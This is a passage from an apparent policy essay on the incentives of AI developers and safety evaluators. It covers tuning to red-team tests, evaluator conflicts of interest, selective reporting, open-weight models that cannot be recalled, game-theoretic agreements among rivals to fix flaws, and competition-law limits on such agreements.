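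Tuning a system to the test can still be useful. FAR.AI built its attacks from more than 60 publicly documented techniques, so a company that blocked them all would also stop criminals who rely on those techniques. But its ranking would then overstate how well its system resists new attacks.

Developers may also choose evaluators they expect to be lenient, because a company that publishes a strict evaluator's results can look worse than a rival that hired a lenient one. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks, none of which contains a promise to let outsiders write their reports without interference. They also found that xAI dropped a commitment to external testing of its safeguards between the February and August 2025 versions of its framework.

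Even a respected evaluator can have ties to the companies it ranks. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that Gray Swan sells security services to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and that its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. There is no sign that these ties affected its ranking, but a competitor with a poor result has a reason to bring them up. A joint evaluation can reduce this problem by having the same group of evaluators test every company, with no single developer choosing the group's members.

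Companies also quote the results that suit them. Leicht argues that alarming findings about a model's abilities can serve as advertising, since a model that is dangerously good at planning or hacking is probably good at a lot of other work. Developers can encourage such findings through the access they give and the results they feature in system cards. He also warns that when worrying results never affect a release, everyone gets used to ignoring them. The result is mutual inaction, in which a company that releases its model regardless doesn't stand out. Evaluators could ask developers to include a result's main limitation whenever they quote it, and to include rivals' results when they quote a comparison.

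A company that expects a bad result may decline to take part. In the summer 2026 AI Safety Index, the five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey all scored higher than the four that didn't. Part of this gap is due to the Index's method, which rewards companies for answering. A report that left out the companies that stayed away would make the industry look better than it is and let those companies escape comparison. Organisers should announce in advance that they will list every company they invited, and test the public products of those that refuse.

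### Developers who can't recall their models

Fixing a flaw is harder for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. They can publish a corrected version, but they can't recall the old copies, and people who want the weaker safeguards will keep using those. Users with some technical skill can also remove safeguards from the new version.

Suppose in the example that a fix prevents only half of the damage to the developer's reputation because the old copies stay in use. If two open-weight developers both fix the flaw, each loses 4 on the repair and 2.5 in reputation, a total of 6.5. If neither does, each loses 5. Both are worse off fixing the flaw, so an agreement to fix it wouldn't help even if they trusted each other completely. Evaluators can do more good by testing such models before release, while the developer can still correct every copy.

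After release, evaluators should also report the flaw to the companies that host the model or build products on it. Those companies can switch to the new version or add their own filters, and they could lose customers if they do neither.

Whitehead reports that open-weight models did worst in Gray Swan's ranking. Their developers are also less able to avoid scrutiny, because evaluators can download the models without asking. The Network's first two joint exercises used only models that anyone could download. A group that tests whatever is easiest to get may therefore publish a lot about open-weight developers and very little about their closed rivals, which would give those rivals an undeserved advantage.

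### Agreements among rivals

If each developer is afraid to fix a flaw alone, they could agree to fix it together. In the basic version of the example, such an agreement is fragile because a developer can break even by cheating instead of losing 4 by complying. But the two will usually face similar choices again. If one breach ends the cooperation, the cheat gains 4 once and then loses an extra 1 in every later round, so it ends up worse off if more than four rounds follow. This deterrent works only if each developer can find out what the other did, which again requires retests. If being the only company with the flaw unfixed brings an extra loss, neither side gains by breaking the agreement, so it needs much less enforcement.

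Support for broader agreements grew in 2026. Coxon wrote that the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements on pace between American companies more viable. But the Future of Life Institute found that the companies' calls for a pause required several well-resourced developers, including some in China, to stop at the same time on identical, verifiable terms, and that none had committed to stopping first. Companies should find it much easier to agree to repair a specific flaw by a set date, because they can define the repair and check it.

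Competition law restricts what rivals may agree to do. American law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. EU law bans agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that share their benefits with consumers and restrict competition no more than necessary. The legal questions depend on what the companies want to do together.

| Agreement | Problem it could solve | Main competition-law question |
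|---|---|---|
| Share reports of flaws | An attack on one product often works on others | Do the reports reveal prices, release dates or other business plans? |
| Meet a minimum safeguard by the same date | Nobody wants to fix the flaw first | Does the standard shut out smaller rivals or stop anyone from doing better? |
| Delay releases until everyone has fixed the flaw | A company that waits alone loses customers | Would a less restrictive agreement work just as well? |

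A safety motive doesn't make an agreement between competitors legal. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from competing on price, rejecting its argument that cheap work would endanger the public. The European Commission has been more willing to accept agreements that improve products. In 1999, it let manufacturers agree to stop selling their least energy-efficient washing machines. But in 2021, it fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement on AI safeguards should therefore set a minimum and leave every company free to exceed it.

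The companies can reduce the legal risk by asking the authorities first. The US Department of Justice, for example, reviews proposed arrangements and says whether it would currently expect to challenge them. If a regulator orders every company to make the same repair, most of the difficulty goes away, because the companies don't have to agree on anything.

The evaluators could also act as a go-between. Each developer would tell them privately whether it would fix the flaw if the others did, and the evaluators would announce a common deadline once all had said yes. No developer would have to go first, but competition authorities can treat rivals who coordinate through a third party as if they had agreed directly. It is safer for the evaluators to set the deadline themselves, ask each developer separately to meet it, and not tell any developer what they learn about another's release plans.
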